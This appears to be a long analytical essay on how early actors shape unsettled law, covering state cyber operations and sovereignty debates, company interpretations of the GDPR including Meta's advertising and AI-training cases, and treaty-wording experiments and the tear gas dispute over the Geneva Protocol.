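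Under the British reading, the question is whether A coerced B. The budget is B's to decide, but A only read it and did not try to change it. Braverman distinguished coercion from "routine and legitimate information-gathering," so A has probably not broken international law. B can still expel A's diplomats, impose sanctions that its treaties allow, or charge the hackers under its own criminal law, but it cannot stop paying what it owes.

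The *Tallinn Manual* treats sovereignty as a rule, but under its approach A would probably not have violated that rule either. It bases violations mainly on physical damage, loss of functionality, or interference with inherently governmental functions such as elections and tax collection, and it records no agreement on which lesser effects count. It also does not treat peacetime spying as unlawful in itself.

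If A threatened to publish the emails unless B cut a tax, the intrusion would be part of a coercive scheme and unlawful on every reading. The same would probably be true if the hackers crashed the ministry's payment system and the government could not pay pensions. Braverman argued in 2022 that an operation can be coercive if it deprives a state of control over such matters, even when nobody can identify a specific act the state was forced to take. Her examples included shutting down hospital computers, cutting power to homes and disrupting tax collection. This broader idea brings the British reading closer to the French one for destructive operations, but does not resolve the dispute over quiet copying.

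The two readings also have different consequences if B hacks back. Suppose B breaks into A's server and deletes the stolen files. Under the French reading, B has now breached A's sovereignty too and needs to justify this as a countermeasure. Under the British reading, B may not need a justification, because no rule protects A's server from an intrusion that coerces nobody. The British reading therefore takes away a legal remedy but also makes it less necessary for states with capable hackers, while states without them lose the remedy and get little in return.

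A similar case occurred in 2015, when the United States discovered that hackers had taken the records of about 22 million people from its federal personnel office. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect. He said one had to "kind of salute" the Chinese and that the United States would not have hesitated given the same opportunity. His reaction fits the British reading better than the French one, though he was not stating a legal position.

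### Have states followed the manual?

In 2018, two international lawyers, Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany, examined eleven cyber operations that took place after the manual's first edition appeared and asked whether the governments involved had behaved as though they accepted its rules. They found it unclear whether states were ready to accept them. Victim states often avoided legal language even when they publicly blamed another state, and governments differed in how much legal certainty they wanted.

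National position papers have since provided more direct evidence. France rejected the view of most Tallinn experts that the "unwilling or unable" test applies to self-defense against non-state groups that carry out large-scale cyberattacks. France also takes a broader view of what counts as an "attack" in wartime, a term that triggers many of the rules protecting civilians. For France, a cyber operation can be an attack if it stops a system from providing its service, even temporarily and without physical damage.

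Yet the manual has influenced how governments discuss the subject. In the July 2026 debate, Costa Rica listed signs that an operation may matter legally: physical harm, systems that stop working and interference in core government tasks. Its list closely matches the experts' test. Britain recommended a 2025 handbook to states drafting their own positions, which University of Exeter scholars wrote with the Estonian and Japanese foreign ministries and the Tallinn center. A government that uses such a handbook may accept the experts' list of questions even if it rejects some of their answers.

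For some years, most governments that had published detailed positions were Western. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* (2025) reports that Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea released papers before the UN group's final session that year. By July 2026, according to the European Union, Estonia and Ireland, more than 100 states had published a position individually or through a regional group. That is over half the UN's members, but most of them are counted through one of two collective texts from 2024, one from the African Union, which has 55 members, and the other from the European Union, which has 27. The African states said in the UN debate that each state keeps the right to state its own legal position.

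The African Union's common position affirms that international law governs states' use of information technology in cyberspace, as CCDCOE's *Applicability of international law* records. It goes at least as far as France on sovereignty, treating any unauthorized access by one state to computer infrastructure in another's territory as unlawful, with no minimum level of harm. Under this reading, State A's weekend intrusion into the finance ministry would clearly be a violation. Few African states were early users of offensive cyber operations, so they gave up little by adopting this reading and would gain legal protection if others accepted it.

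Kułaga (2024), in *Mapping the Position of States on the Application of Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, sorts governments' views into three models: sovereignty as a form of international authority, as only a principle, and as more than a principle. According to the ESIL essay, most states that have taken a position accept that sovereignty applies in cyberspace. But some of those states would require a harmful effect for a violation and others would not, so they would disagree about State A.

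### What the UN process has settled

It is mostly settled that existing law applies. Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026), in *International law*, trace the discussions to 1999, when information security formally joined the General Assembly's agenda. The 2013 expert group was the first to agree that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to states' use of information technology. In 2015 another group, which included the United States, Russia and China, listed principles such as non-intervention and the ban on the use of force. It also noted the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction from the law of armed conflict, without naming that body of law.

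The next group failed to reach consensus in 2017, partly because its members disagreed about how international law applies. In 2021 the experts finally named international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), noting that it applies only in armed conflict and that states needed to study how and when its principles apply. In the same year, a working group open to all UN members reaffirmed that international law applies in cyberspace. Its report was less detailed, but every member supported it.

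A second open working group met from 2021 to 2025. Participation grew, and more governments described how they would apply particular rules, but little of this appeared in the text they all had to accept. Thirty-three states, including France, Brazil, Egypt and Germany, later complained that the final report in July 2025 had dropped explicit language on humanitarian law. Cuba and others fear that applying this law to cyberspace would encourage states to militarize cyberspace. The 33 states reply that humanitarian law protects civilians once a conflict exists and does not make conflict more likely.

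The 2025 report created a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which the General Assembly endorsed. The forum's organizational session in March 2026 ended without an agreed agenda, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*. At the July session, Russia, China, Iran and Cuba called for new binding rules, while the European Union, South Korea, Israel and many others thought existing law was enough or that a treaty would be premature. The 33 states proposed five topics for further work and put sovereignty and intervention first, thirteen years after the experts agreed that sovereignty applied. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, scheduled the forum's first specialized group meetings for December 7 to 11, 2026.

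Some states want to say more but lack the staff. Kiribati, with about 120,000 people, told the July session that it had sent three delegates. The officer who would draft its national position also had to handle everything else. Lawyers should be slow to treat such a government's silence as consent.

### What silence gains

The most capable states have a different reason to keep quiet. In the Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), Jeff Biller of the US Air Force Academy finds that states keep affirming that humanitarian law applies to cyber operations in armed conflict while declining to say how. He attributes this to a lack of consensus and a shared reluctance to take positions that could limit operations. States also design their wartime cyber operations to avoid physical destruction or anything else that would clearly count as an attack, so the operations they find most useful are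 often those whose legal status is unsettled.

Biller is writing about wartime, but the same incentive exists in peacetime. A government that declared all unauthorized access unlawful would condemn its own spies, while one that declared it all lawful would have trouble complaining when a rival copied its personnel files. A government that does neither can keep operating and decide case by case whether to object.

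This also creates problems for its own forces. In *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment*, Bobenrieth and Watts (2024) describe US military legal guidance on wartime cyber operations as sparse and some of it as nearly a decade old. They mention a lawyer less than a year out of law school who was the only legal adviser to a large combat exercise for three weeks in 2017, and whose duties included cyber operations. They expect commanders in future wars to rely more on generalist lawyers like her, who would need clearer guidance. Biller suggests that artificial intelligence may force militaries to settle their legal positions, because a military that trains a system to conduct operations at machine speed has to decide which rules to train it on. It could make that decision without telling anyone else.

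Silence may also help a state stop a prohibition from forming. In 2020 Paul Ney, the Pentagon's general counsel, argued that many states had said nothing publicly about countless known intrusions, so they could not have agreed that international law prohibits all of them. Ney did not need to show that the silent states had accepted a right to intrude, as a claim of acquiescence would require, because under the Lotus principle the lack of an agreed ban is enough. But his argument works only if no rule already covers intrusions. France and the African Union believe sovereignty is such a rule, and if they are right, silence about violations does not repeal it.

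The early users have therefore kept their freedom to operate, but they have not persuaded other states to accept a reading of the law that justifies it. Few states openly support Britain's reading, and secret operations could not easily win more support for it. Meanwhile, governments with fewer cyber capabilities have publicly stated the stricter reading.

### Have states agreed on limits without saying so?

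Some strategists think this focus on official statements misses how states actually set limits. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, two American scholars of cyber strategy, argue that rivals have developed an "agreed competition," in which they constantly work inside each other's networks but generally stay below the level of armed conflict. One state intrudes, the other responds with an indictment or an intrusion of its own rather than a missile, and after many such exchanges each has a fair idea of what the other will tolerate. Thomas Schelling called this kind of process tacit bargaining.

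The record fits this account in some ways. Espionage is routine, and openly acknowledged military retaliation for a cyber operation is rare outside existing wars. By 2019, no state had called a cyberattack an armed attack, which also suggests that victims did not want to escalate. If rivals can predict each other's reactions, the limits may restrain them better than a UN text that each reads differently.

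But states may have avoided destructive cyber operations for reasons other than a shared limit. Such operations are hard to carry out, spying is often more useful, and the victim might respond with air strikes. Stuxnet destroyed Iranian equipment without starting a war, so either it fell within the limit or Iran chose not to enforce one. Outsiders could tell these explanations apart more easily if states punished operations that crossed a particular line and consistently ignored those that did not.

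Even a real tacit limit on destructive operations would not settle whether State A could lawfully copy State B's budget. It would only suggest that B should not start a war over the copying. When the United States and China wanted to restrict a particular kind of copying, they did so explicitly. In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage. When American officials accused China of breaking it in 2018, they could cite Xi's statement.

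## How did company practice give data protection law its working meaning?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires companies that use people's data in the EU to tell those people which legal ground they rely on. Companies therefore had to publish a reading of the law when it took effect on May 25, 2018, before any court had ruled on it. A government that breaks into a foreign network, by contrast, can decline to say what law it thinks it is following.

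### What the GDPR left open

The GDPR covers personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This general wording includes things like an advertising profile built from the web pages someone has visited. But it is sometimes unclear whether a person is "identifiable". For example, a hospital might replace patients' names with codes before sending their records to a researcher. The hospital can look up which patient each code refers to but the researcher cannot, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether the researcher holds personal data.

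Anyone who uses personal data needs one of six legal bases, and companies mostly rely on three of them. Consent must be freely given, and people can withdraw it at any time. The contract basis covers uses necessary to perform a contract with the person. The legitimate interests basis covers uses necessary for some interest of the company or a third party, unless the person's interests or rights override it. A company that relies on legitimate interests does not have to ask people first, but they can object.

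Suppose a bakery delivers bread to subscribers. It needs their addresses to perform the contract, but it also wants to study their orders to target advertisements for cakes. One lawyer would say that the customers only bought bread, so the bakery needs their consent. Another would add "personalized cake offers" to the subscription terms and argue that the customers have now bought those too. A third would call the advertising a legitimate interest and cite the GDPR's preamble, which states that direct marketing may be one. The GDPR does not specify whether the data use must be "necessary" for the service that customers think they are getting or the one that the company describes, or how to weigh customers' privacy against the bakery's interest in selling cakes.

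Each EU country has its own data protection regulator. When a company operates across borders, the regulator in the country of its EU headquarters takes the lead. Many large technology companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission is often the first to rule on what the law requires. Other regulators can object, and the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, settles disputes they cannot resolve. A case can easily take four years, and the company keeps using its own reading of the law in the meantime.

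### How a company routine can become the legal standard

According to the sociologist Lauren Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity, a law meant to control organizations from outside can get part of its meaning from those organizations. She developed the theory from American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without defining it, so employers did not know what would count as compliance.

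Personnel managers and lawyers warned employers about lawsuits and recommended written policies, equal opportunity offices and internal grievance procedures. Employers copied one another until nearly every respectable firm had these measures. Managers then ran them with business goals in mind, and might treat a complaint about discrimination as a personality clash. Lawyers began to argue cases in the same terms, so an employee who had skipped the grievance procedure had a weaker case. Finally, judges took the existence of a procedure as evidence that the employer had obeyed the law, without looking closely at whether the procedure worked.

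Grievance procedures fit this account well. Personnel journals promoted them as protection against lawsuits before courts had clearly accepted that they were. In 1998 the US Supreme Court decided that an employer can defend itself against some harassment claims by showing that it took reasonable care and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaints procedure. Edelman and four colleagues examined 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' structures, especially when the plaintiffs had little power.

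Ari Waldman, a law professor, applied the theory to privacy in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) and *Industry Unbound* (2021). Privacy laws also use broad standards, and companies respond by appointing privacy officers, conducting impact assessments and keeping audit records. Software vendors sell products that turn the GDPR into a checklist. Waldman worries that whoever writes the checklist decides what the law requires, and that regulators will accept a completed checklist as proof of compliance.

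In a 2011 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Facebook agreed to have an outside firm assess its privacy program every two years. The assessor, PwC, reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively in the two years to February 2017. During that period, Facebook had learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on a huge number of its users. PwC had accepted the paperwork as evidence of compliance, but the FTC ultimately did not, and it fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019.

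Edelman's best evidence comes from American judges in discrimination cases, so it may not apply to European privacy regulators. Growing deference is also not necessarily a mistake, because some of the structures work. In a 2006 study of 708 American workplaces, Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly found that employers who made someone responsible for diversity later had more women and Black managers, while diversity training did little. In privacy, Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed corporate privacy officers and were more hopeful than Waldman. They thought that broad standards and active regulators had pushed some firms to do more than the law strictly required. Waldman's interviews are good evidence of how companies work, but weaker evidence on whether any court has adopted a company's reading of the law.

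Cookie banners are a good European test of whether common practice shapes the law, because the practice spread widely but the courts did not accept it. In 2020 Midas Nouwens and colleagues studied 680 popular British websites that used one of the five leading consent tools. Only 11.8 percent met the minimum conditions that the researchers drew from European law. The EU Court of Justice had already rejected pre-ticked boxes in 2019, and in 2022 Belgium's regulator found that the advertising industry's shared framework for such banners broke the GDPR. Poor banners still remained common. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen 2026) explains that EU governments now propose requiring websites to let people refuse with one click and to wait four months before asking again. For years, then, the industry determined how websites asked visitors for consent, although a court would probably have applied its own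 stricter standard if a visitor had sued.

### Meta's contract with its users

Meta, then called Facebook, made the boldest use of the contract basis. It had relied on consent to use people's data for personalized advertising, but shortly before the GDPR took effect, it rewrote its terms of service and told users to click "I accept" or lose access. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*, the company argued that a user who clicked had entered a contract for a personalized service, that the ads were part of that service, and that Meta therefore needed the data to perform the contract. If this was right, users could not refuse personalized ads and keep their accounts.

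The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, filed complaints on the day the GDPR took effect. It argued that Meta was forcing people to consent and calling it a contract. Noyb's *Irish DPC greenlights Facebook's "GDPR bypass"* cites a survey the group commissioned of 1,000 Facebook users, in which 64 percent thought they had given consent and only 1.6 percent saw a contract about advertising. The survey supports noyb's account of what users understood, but it could not settle the legal question, because people often misunderstand contracts that still bind them.

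In 2019 the other regulators, acting through the European Data Protection Board, issued guidelines saying that online services generally do not need behavioral advertising to perform their contracts with users. The Irish regulator still found, in a draft decision that noyb published in October 2021, that Facebook had no obligation to rely only on consent. "Nor has Facebook purported to rely on consent under the GDPR," the draft added, as quoted by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. The draft did fault Facebook for not telling users clearly which legal basis it was using, and proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million. By noyb's estimate, that was about 0.048 percent of Facebook's global revenue, while the GDPR allows fines of up to 4 percent.

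The Irish regulator had a serious argument that personalized ads were central to the bargain users accepted, since Facebook and Instagram make their money from them. Ten of the 47 other regulators involved replied that the real contract was narrower, and that people join a social network to use the network. The difficulty with the Irish view is that a company could make almost any use of data "necessary" by describing its service broadly enough. A bakery that delivers bread, for example, could justify using customers' data for marketing by describing personalized cake marketing as part of its service.

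The Board overruled the Irish regulator on December 5, 2022. Its chair, Andrea Jelinek, said in the EDPB's *Facebook and Instagram decisions* that the advertising was not necessary for "an alleged contract" with users. In January 2023, the Irish regulator announced fines of €210 million over Facebook and €180 million over Instagram and gave Meta three months to comply. Meta then switched its legal basis to legitimate interests. Whitaker, of the law firm Mills & Reeve, notes that this worried regulators across the EU and that Norway's regulator urged Ireland to impose a temporary ban.

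In July 2023, the EU Court of Justice rejected most of companies' remaining arguments for using personal data without consent, in a case that began with Germany's competition authority. *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, a summary by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), gives the Court's tests. A social network can rely on a contract to combine data from other sites and apps only if this is "objectively indispensable" to the main subject of the contract. It can rely on legitimate interests only if the use of data is strictly necessary and users' rights do not override the company's interest. The Court also reasoned that people on a free social network cannot reasonably expect it to use their data for personalized ads without their consent. The ruling also allowed competition authorities to consider breaches of the GDPR, so a company can no longer count on its lead regulator being the only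 one to examine how it interprets the law.

### What the early reading earned

Meta kept the contract basis from May 2018 until April 2023. It then relied on legitimate interests until November 2023, when it began asking European users to either consent to personalized ads or pay a monthly fee. The company went almost five and a half years without asking for the consent that the Court said it needed.

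According to Meta's annual reports, its revenue from Europe, including countries outside the EU, was roughly $93 billion for 2019 through 2022, nearly all from advertising. The two fines came to about $410 million, less than half of one percent of that revenue. If the contract reading raised Meta's European revenue by half a percent, it more than paid for the fines. We do not know how much it raised revenue, since Meta would have sold plenty of ads under any reading and many users would have consented. But half a percent is a small increase, and the fines also covered Meta's failure to explain its legal basis.

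Private lawsuits may raise the amount companies pay for using data unlawfully. In November 2025 a Madrid court ordered Meta to pay Spanish news publishers €479 million for gaining an unfair advantage in advertising by using data unlawfully between May 2018 and August 2023. The court estimated that Meta's advertising in Spain brought in more than €5 billion over that period. Meta said it would appeal. If the award stands, publishers in one country will have won more than the Irish regulator's two fines for the whole EU combined, and publishers elsewhere would have good reason to sue too.

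By the time the contract reading was reversed, Meta had profited from it for five years and had a new reading to replace it, under which users could either consent or pay a fee. That choice led to another dispute, and in April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million over it under a separate law on large digital platforms.

### Training AI on personal data

AI developers collected text and images from the web for years without first arguing publicly that they had a legal basis. Much of that material contained names, opinions and details of people's lives. Regulators only began to pay close attention after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 Italy's regulator temporarily stopped the service from processing Italian users' data, partly because it saw no legal basis for collecting so much personal data for training. It soon told OpenAI to stop relying on contract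 and use either consent or legitimate interests. OpenAI could not in practice get consent from everyone who had ever posted on a public website, so legitimate interests was the only option left.

Meta planned to start training its models on European users' public posts in June 2024. After noyb complained in 11 countries, Meta paused at the Irish regulator's request, and the regulator asked the European Data Protection Board for a common position. In Opinion 28/2024, issued that December, the Board accepted that legitimate interests can justify training if the interest is lawful and specific, the developer needs the personal data to pursue it, and people's rights do not outweigh it. It said regulators should consider what people could reasonably expect and what the developer did to reduce the harm, for example by filtering data or offering an easy way to object.

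The Board also considered models that developers had already trained unlawfully. A regulator may order a developer to delete a dataset or even a whole model. But if the finished model is anonymous, meaning that nobody is likely to be able to extract personal data from it, the original breach should not make later use of the model unlawful. A developer that trained a model before finding out whether the training was lawful might therefore be able to keep it.

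Meta announced in April 2025 that it would go ahead, and a German consumer group asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop it. The court refused on May 23, four days before training was due to start. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and could not achieve it as well by milder means. It gave weight to Meta's measures, noting that the posts were already public and that users could object or make their posts private. This resembles Edelman's last step, in which a judge relies on safeguards that the company designed. Still, the judges did weigh those safeguards, and the urgent proceedings allowed only a preliminary look at the law.

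In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a bill amending several digital laws at once. It would have written into the GDPR that companies could rely on legitimate interests to train or operate AI, subject to conditions, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. National governments changed their minds about the clause more than once. In April 2026, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that they opposed it. The clause was also missing from the text of May 21, as Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) noted, but it had been restored by early October.

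The governments agreed on their position on October 21, 2026, and the Council of the EU announced it the same day in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to Cornelißen, the new Article 88bis confirms that developers can process personal data without consent on the basis of legitimate interests. Developers must still balance those interests against people's rights, and people can still object. Training data may include sensitive data, such as health records, only incidentally. A developer that finds any must remove it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs.

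noyb's *AI* (2026) reads the same article very differently. It argues that companies would automatically have an overriding interest whenever they use data "in the context of AI," and that the safeguards only repeat duties that the GDPR already imposes. So the governments' attempt to settle one question may have produced a new unsettled rule. If the balancing test survives, a court could still stop a particular company's training. If noyb is right, the test would almost always favor the company.

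The article is not law yet. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the governments cannot begin negotiations with the European Parliament until Parliament has its own position. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that this should come in February 2027. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Parliament's two lead negotiators are far apart and had more than 1,500 amendments to work through. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, says she will not compromise on data protection, while the conservative Aura Salla wants "a real deregulation agenda." Spain, Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia had also objected to the AI clause, and the last three complained that the GDPR is supposed to be technology-neutral.

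### Did practice lead the law?

The case that the law already allowed AI training is fairly strong. The legitimate interests basis is older than the GDPR, and its wording does not exclude any technology. In October 2024 the EU Court of Justice confirmed that a purely commercial interest can be legitimate. The Board also accepted legitimate interests in principle, even though Meta's plan to train on Europeans' posts was still on hold and the Board could have told it to get consent without making it throw anything away.

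But when the Board considered the question, millions of Europeans already used models that other developers had trained on scraped web pages, and a consent requirement would have put the legality of those models in doubt. Regulators had been much stricter with Clearview AI, an American company that scraped billions of photographs to build a face recognition tool. In 2022 the Italian, Greek and French regulators each fined it €20 million and found that it had no legal basis for processing the data. Unlike those developers, Clearview used biometric data to identify strangers, and it had no large group of European users who would miss its product. I expect the first difference explains more of the outcome, but the second may have mattered too.

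Early practice can also influence the outcome of the balancing test, because the test depends partly on what people reasonably expect. In 2023 the Court counted users' expectations against Meta. But expectations change as companies announce new uses of data and people get used to them. Someone posting holiday photos today could probably expect an AI developer to use them, mostly because developers have been doing it, while someone posting in 2012 could not have.

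The Omnibus complicates both sides' arguments. The Commission would have had little reason to propose a new article if the GDPR clearly allowed training. But the EU's data protection authorities supported the clause with added safeguards in February 2026 (Agence Europe, 2026), which they would hardly have done if the GDPR clearly prohibited training. The most likely explanation is that the law left room for training, and that early practice had made a strict reading much harder to impose by the time anyone asked for one. Regulators and one German appeals court now support the reading that allows training, but the EU Court of Justice has not ruled on it.

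The difficulty of reversing a practice helps explain why Meta lost on advertising and has done better on AI. To comply with the advertising decisions, Meta had to show people a new screen and accept lower revenue from those who refused. A developer that loses a case about training data may have to retrain a model. The legal wording also mattered, because "necessary for a contract" is a more definite test for a court to apply than a balance of interests.

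### When the regulator moves first

Inside the EU, companies acted while regulators were still working out their answers, but abroad the EU itself has often been the first mover. The law professor Anu Bradford named its influence on other countries the "Brussels effect." *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) divides this effect into two forms: de facto, when companies follow EU rules outside the EU because one version of a product is cheaper than two, and de jure, when other governments adopt similar laws.

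The de facto effect depends on a market too large to abandon, rules stricter than those elsewhere, and regulators capable of enforcing them. Customers must also keep buying when compliance makes the product more expensive or worse. Above all, running separate versions must cost a lot. Microsoft announced in May 2018 that it would extend the main GDPR rights to its customers worldwide. Just before the GDPR took effect, Facebook instead moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish terms of service to its American ones, which put them outside the GDPR's reach. Changing a contract for one region is much cheaper than redesigning a physical product, so privacy rules may spread this way less reliably than, say, chemical safety rules.

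Governments may copy EU law because they think it is good or because they want to make trade easier for companies that already comply. The EU also lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it considers adequate, and Japan adopted extra rules to obtain this status in 2019. Those rules are good evidence of EU influence because they met a specific EU demand, but they covered only data from the EU. The number of countries with privacy laws is weaker evidence. The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf counted 162 by 2023, but many of the laws predate the GDPR, and governments had their own reasons to worry about privacy. The United States still has no comprehensive federal privacy law.

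When a country copies the GDPR's wording, its regulator may have to interpret unsettled terms before European regulators do. Brazil's 2018 data protection law closely resembles the GDPR and includes a legitimate interests basis. In July 2024, while European regulators were still discussing Meta's plans, Brazil's authority ordered the company to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts and threatened daily fines, doubting that legitimate interests could justify the practice. It lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta agreed to inform users better and make it easier for them to object. Brazil's regulator was the first to enforce an interpretation of the shared wording against Meta's AI training, and it settled on roughly the same compromise that the European Board reached in December.

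## Do rules written in advance hold against the first users?

When Brazil's regulator stopped Meta from training AI on Brazilians' posts, it applied a law that legislators had passed before most people had heard of language models. People who write rules in advance have to word them for technologies that nobody can describe yet. They can name exactly what they want to restrict, or use a broad category and hope it covers whatever comes next. Canfil, who distinguishes general wording from vague wording, ran an experiment to test which choice better restrains a government that has a new technology and wants to use it.

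### The satellite experiment

Canfil recruited 450 law students and lawyers, mostly through the national security law societies of five American law schools, for a writing contest with about $25,000 in prizes. Each read an invented treaty, a report on a new satellite called XNS, and instructions from a client, then wrote a legal brief. The suggested time was thirty minutes, but the median participant spent more than two hours.

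The scenario is set in 2039, when orbits are crowded. Ten years earlier, every country ratified an Orbital Convention that allows each country 1,000 "restricted" satellites and any number of "permitted" ones. The country that invented XNS has reached its limit on restricted satellites, so it can lawfully launch XNS only if XNS counts as permitted.

Canfil randomly varied the satellite, the treaty and the client, which made eight versions of the exercise:

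- XNS was either familiar or novel. The familiar version differed from older satellites only in how often it passed back through its starting point. The novel version never repeated its path, because it followed the combined gravity of the Earth, Sun and Moon.
- The treaty defined restricted satellites in either specific or general terms. For example, the specific text referred to a "planetary barycenter," a center of mass that involves a planet, where the general text had "gravitational centerpoint."
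- The client was either a neutral UN registration office or the government that had invented XNS and called it a top national priority.

Participants said whether XNS was restricted and how confident they were. Canfil combined the answers into a score from −3 (certainly permitted) to +3 (certainly restricted). The regression in the appendix, which Canfil published as *Supplementary Material for Convergent Flexibility*, implies these average scores for the neutral client:

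| Treaty text | Familiar satellite | Novel satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | +2.19 | −2.04 |
| General | +0.56 | +1.14 |

Lawyers given the specific text were fairly sure that it covered the familiar satellite and fairly sure that it did not cover the novel one. Those given the general text leaned toward reading it as restricting both satellites. The specific text would be the better choice if drafters knew that only familiar satellites would ever fly, but a single unforeseen feature was enough to make lawyers think it did not apply.

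Canfil's article gives two coefficients, 1.659 and −4.837, in a way that readers could easily mistake for average scores. The second cannot be one, because the scale stops at −3. The figure of 1.659 is the gap between the specific and general texts when the satellite is familiar, and −4.837 is the change in that gap when the satellite is novel. Together they mean that lawyers judging the novel satellite scored about 3.2 points lower with the specific text than with the general one. (The appendix's figures differ very slightly.)

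The client's wishes made little difference to the advisers' conclusions. Advisers to the government that had invented XNS scored 0.272 points lower than advisers to the neutral office, a gap that could easily be chance (p above 0.1). But among those who recommended restraint, advisers to the neutral office mostly relied on the plain meaning of the text, while the government's advisers wrote more about credibility. One warned that the country risked "being exposed to the global community as selfish actors."

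Canfil thinks general wording restrains a first mover through its own lawyers. They see the new device as another example of the rule's broad category, and they expect foreign lawyers to see it that way too. They then tell their government that a permissive reading would look like bad faith. If Canfil is right, the rule can work before anyone protests, because these lawyers advise against the launch.

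### What the experiment leaves out

The lawyers who read the general text did not agree much. On average, they leaned the same way for both satellites, but their individual scores typically fell about 2.2 points from what the appendix's regression would predict, a wide spread on a seven-point scale. The appendix's figures imply a spread of only about 1.4 points among those who read the specific text. A government that asked two of these lawyers about the general text might well have received different answers.

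Part of the reason may be that the general text was also vague. Two of its four key provisions used broader categories than the specific text, and the other two used vaguer ones. Canfil combined generality and vagueness on purpose to make the test harder, since vagueness should have made the lawyers disagree more. This makes their lean toward restriction more impressive. But no participant saw a text that was only general or only vague, so the experiment cannot measure the separate effects of generality and vagueness.

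The finding about clients is also uncertain, since its margin of error includes effects as large as 0.6 points. In one version of the analysis, an interested client lowered the average score for the familiar satellite under the general text by 0.62 points, almost to the middle of the scale. This result is just short of statistical significance and is one of several comparisons, so it may be a fluke. Still, it would make sense for a client's wishes to matter most when lawyers are unsure what the wording means.

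These lawyers were 26 years old on average, 60 percent were still students, and 69 percent were US citizens. Canfil counts third-year law students as practitioners. The participants had less reason to please their client than most government lawyers do. No minister could fire them or turn to a more helpful colleague instead. The prizes went to clear and persuasive briefs, and Canfil told participants that a well-known law professor would be a judge. The lawyers who wrote the al-Awlaki memo, by contrast, worked for the officials planning the strike. Canfil acknowledges that some governments ask lawyers only for the best justification of a decision they have already made.

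The experiment also stops before any first move. Participants saw how the UN had classified older satellites, but nobody had launched anything like XNS. The results therefore suggest how a text affects the advice a first mover receives. They do not show whether the same lawyers would keep recommending restraint after a rival had launched fifty such satellites and nobody had objected.

### Tear gas in Vietnam

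Canfil also examines two real disputes over chemical weapons, and presents one as a success for general wording. The 1925 Geneva Protocol, at under 350 words, condemns the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases, and of all analogous liquids, materials or devices." It does not mention tear gas, and governments that had joined it kept using tear gas against rioters at home.

In March 1965, news broke that American and South Vietnamese forces had used much stronger kinds of tear gas in combat. President Lyndon Johnson's administration expected the controversy to pass. Secretary of State Dean Rusk argued that the gas was more humane than ordinary weapons, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara walked through a cloud of it to show that the effects wore off. But even close allies complained, and Johnson withdrew the Army's authority to use the gas without presidential permission.

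The United States had not ratified the Protocol, so it could leave the legal question open until 1969. President Richard Nixon then wanted to join, because membership would give the United States more influence over talks on a new chemical weapons treaty. His administration reviewed whether the country could join and keep using tear gas, and concluded that the balance of opinion probably favored the restrictive reading because the Protocol's wording was so broad. Among American allies, only Australia, which had troops in Vietnam, and Portugal, which was fighting a colonial war in Africa, were willing to support the American reading openly. In 1975 the United States ratified the Protocol, and President Gerald Ford issued an order renouncing the first use of tear gas in war.

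Canfil treats this outcome as acceptance of the restrictive reading, but the United States changed its conduct without changing its reading of the law. When Nixon sent the Protocol to the Senate in 1970, his administration stated its understanding that the Protocol did not cover tear gas, and the Senate's Foreign Relations Committee refused to go ahead on those terms. Ford's order avoided the disagreement by renouncing tear gas "as a matter of national policy," with exceptions such as controlling rioting prisoners and rescuing downed aircrews.

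Britain's record also counts against the idea that everyone reads general words the same way. In 1930 Britain told other governments that the Protocol banned tear gas in war. In 1970, with the text unchanged, it announced that the Protocol did not cover CS, a type of tear gas that police had begun using in Northern Ireland a few months earlier.

The 1930 statement suggests another reason why the American reading met so much resistance. The United States was the first to use the new gases on a large scale, but other governments had put the restrictive reading on record 35 years earlier, so critics could cite that position as well as the broad wording. Nixon's wish to join the Protocol also helped critics, because it gave other members something to withhold. A government that did not care about membership could have ignored the argument for longer.

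The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention includes a clause in which each party "undertakes not to use riot control agents as a method of warfare," according to the treaty text published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction. The negotiators would have had much less reason to add this clause if everyone had already accepted that the Protocol's general wording covered tear gas.

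### Did novichok escape the Chemical Weapons Convention?

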